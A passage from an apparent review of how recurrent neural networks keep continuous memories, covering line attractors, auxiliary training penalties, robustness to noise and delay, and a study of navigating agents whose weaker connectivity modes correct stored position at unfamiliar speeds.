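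There is no such comparison for longer delays. The studies of MAR and TCR measured how often and how quickly networks learn, but did not lengthen the delay for matched networks with and without the penalty. Brownell changed the objective and scored late activity, but selected the networks' settings at the same time. The dividing and subtractive networks have different equations but the same objective. It is therefore unknown whether a penalty that helps a network find a line attractor also helps the memory last beyond the trained delay. Ghazizadeh and Ching's drifting networks tolerated a doubled delay and then gradually lost the digit, so a mechanism that works at a moderately longer delay can still fail at one that is longer still.

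### More noise

A network that uses a line attractor should perform gradually worse as noise in its state increases, and the dividing networks did. They were trained with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and their test error rose smoothly as the test noise increased from 0 to 0.3. Larger networks had lower errors at every noise level. The test did not include the GRUs, LSTMs or subtractive networks, so it cannot show whether the flat ring was the reason the error rose gradually.

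Making the units leaky, so that they carry over part of their previous activity, can also help. *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy* (2026) compares leaky and plain networks on tracking a position from velocity. The leaky networks had lower errors on paths of 20 and 50 steps and at every noise level tested. Paths this short are a weak test of how long a memory lasts.

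Mo's experiment on training objectives examined how the shape of the stored memory affects the noise in the answer. On a circle of radius r, a random push of size σ along the circle changes the angle by σ/r, so a larger circle stores an angle more precisely. If the network stores two angles on two circles whose squared radii must add up to 2, equal circles give a total error variance of 2σ² per step. Squared radii of 1.6 and 0.4 give 3.1σ², because shrinking one circle adds more error than enlarging the other removes.

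The best shape depends on the noise. If the noise variance is four times as large on the second circle, the best squared radii are 2/3 and 4/3, with a total error of 4.5 compared with 5 for equal circles. If the noise later becomes equal again, this shape has an error of 2.25, compared with 2 for equal circles.

Mo added a term to the training loss that penalizes noise variance in the decoded memory. With this penalty, networks that stored two angles were more accurate under noise at 256 steps in all 20 pairs of runs, and their accuracy without noise stayed within a margin Mo had fixed in advance. Training directly with noise also improved accuracy under noise but reduced it without noise. In networks with four or eight angles, a penalty tuned to uneven noise worked better than one that assumed even noise when the test noise was uneven, and worse when it was even, as the calculation suggests.

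This is good evidence that an auxiliary objective can improve an existing continuous memory. However, the objective needs a description of the noise, and it can hurt performance when that description is wrong. It also differs from MAR and TCR, which push some units towards steady activity without estimating how noise affects the answer.

Qian and Pehlevan's similarity-penalized networks had no ring attractor, but some of them outperformed ordinary networks under heavy input noise, depending on the task. The comparison therefore does not show that a ring is the best choice under heavy noise.

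### New speeds

In a network that tracks its position by adding up its speed, a line attractor stores the total but doesn't ensure that each speed adds the right amount. That depends on the input weights and the nonlinearity.

A small error in this conversion can go unnoticed in training. Suppose an agent trains at speeds around 3 and its memory advances by 1.1s − 0.3 at each step, where s is the speed. The advance is exactly 3 at speed 3, but it is 1.35 at speed 1.5, which is 10% too little, and 6.3 at speed 6, which is 5% too much. If the agent has to stop after 70 units, it stops after about 78 at speed 1.5 and about 67 at speed 6. Even a perfect line attractor would not correct these errors, because it would only preserve the totals it receives.

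Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, studied this problem in agents that run along a virtual track 200 units long, with a reward zone from 95 to 105. At each step the agent chooses to stop or go, and if it goes, it moves at a random speed that it receives as input on the next step. A signal marks the reward zone on half the trials, and on the rest the agent has to work out where it is. The agents learned from reward using proximal policy optimization, as Kononov and colleagues' agents did.

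The researchers trained 162 networks of different sizes and designs, and about half earned more than 95% of the possible reward. They analyzed one network of 512 rectifier units most closely. It still stopped in the right place at half and at double the speeds used in training. This rules out counting time as its strategy, because a slower agent would then have stopped short of the right place.

To find out which connections made this possible, Hawes and Nolan split the recurrent weight matrix into 512 rank-one matrices, called modes, and ordered them by strength. Activity in the two strongest modes followed the agent's position closely and carried almost no information about speed. Most analyses of line attractors describe this kind of low-dimensional mechanism.

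At the training speeds, the network still earned more than 75% of the reward when cut to its five strongest modes, but it needed at least 224 modes to earn more than 99%. At half speed, a network cut to 128 modes earned no reward on the trials without a signal, and cut-down networks either did not stop or tended to stop too late. At double speed, heavily cut networks tended to stop too early. The calculation above gives errors in the same directions.

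The weaker modes correct the position stored in the two strongest modes. When the agent's speed changed suddenly for one step, this position was wrong at first but returned to the correct value at the next step. If the researchers cut the network to two modes just before that next step, the error remained. Removing the connections from the weaker modes onto either of the two strongest reduced the reward to zero on trials without a signal. In a two-dimensional maze, too, networks with 64 modes collected all the reward, but their stored position was inaccurate and their routes were inefficient.

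Removing modes from a trained network shows that this network relies on them, but not that a network trained with few modes from the start would fail at new speeds.

The experiment also shows that a line attractor can exist only under some inputs. While the agent moves, a stable fixed point slightly ahead of the stored position draws the network's state forward. While the agent stands still, fixed points along the track before the reward zone form an approximate line attractor, which preserves the stored position.

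Hawes and Nolan trained another model on a version of the task in which the speed was never zero. When they set the speed to zero after training, the network's state left its usual path and the network lost track of its position. It could add up its movements but had not learned to hold the total when movement stopped. This result comes from a single model, but it suggests that training has to include pauses for a network to remember during them, even when it already tracks the quantity well.

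The findings on weak modes are also relevant to the dividing networks. These networks concentrated 99% of the strength of their recurrent weights in about 35 to 38 of 256 dimensions, compared with more than 240 for the GRUs and LSTMs. The remaining 1% could contain the corrections for unusual speeds, but the tests on the dividing networks used only velocities within the training range.

No study has compared networks trained with and without an auxiliary objective at new speeds. One such objective, MAR, pushes the connections onto each memory unit towards zero, but in Hawes and Nolan's network many weak connections onto the slow modes carry the corrections. A strong penalty might therefore produce a cleaner line attractor but larger errors when the agent moves faster or slower than it did in training.
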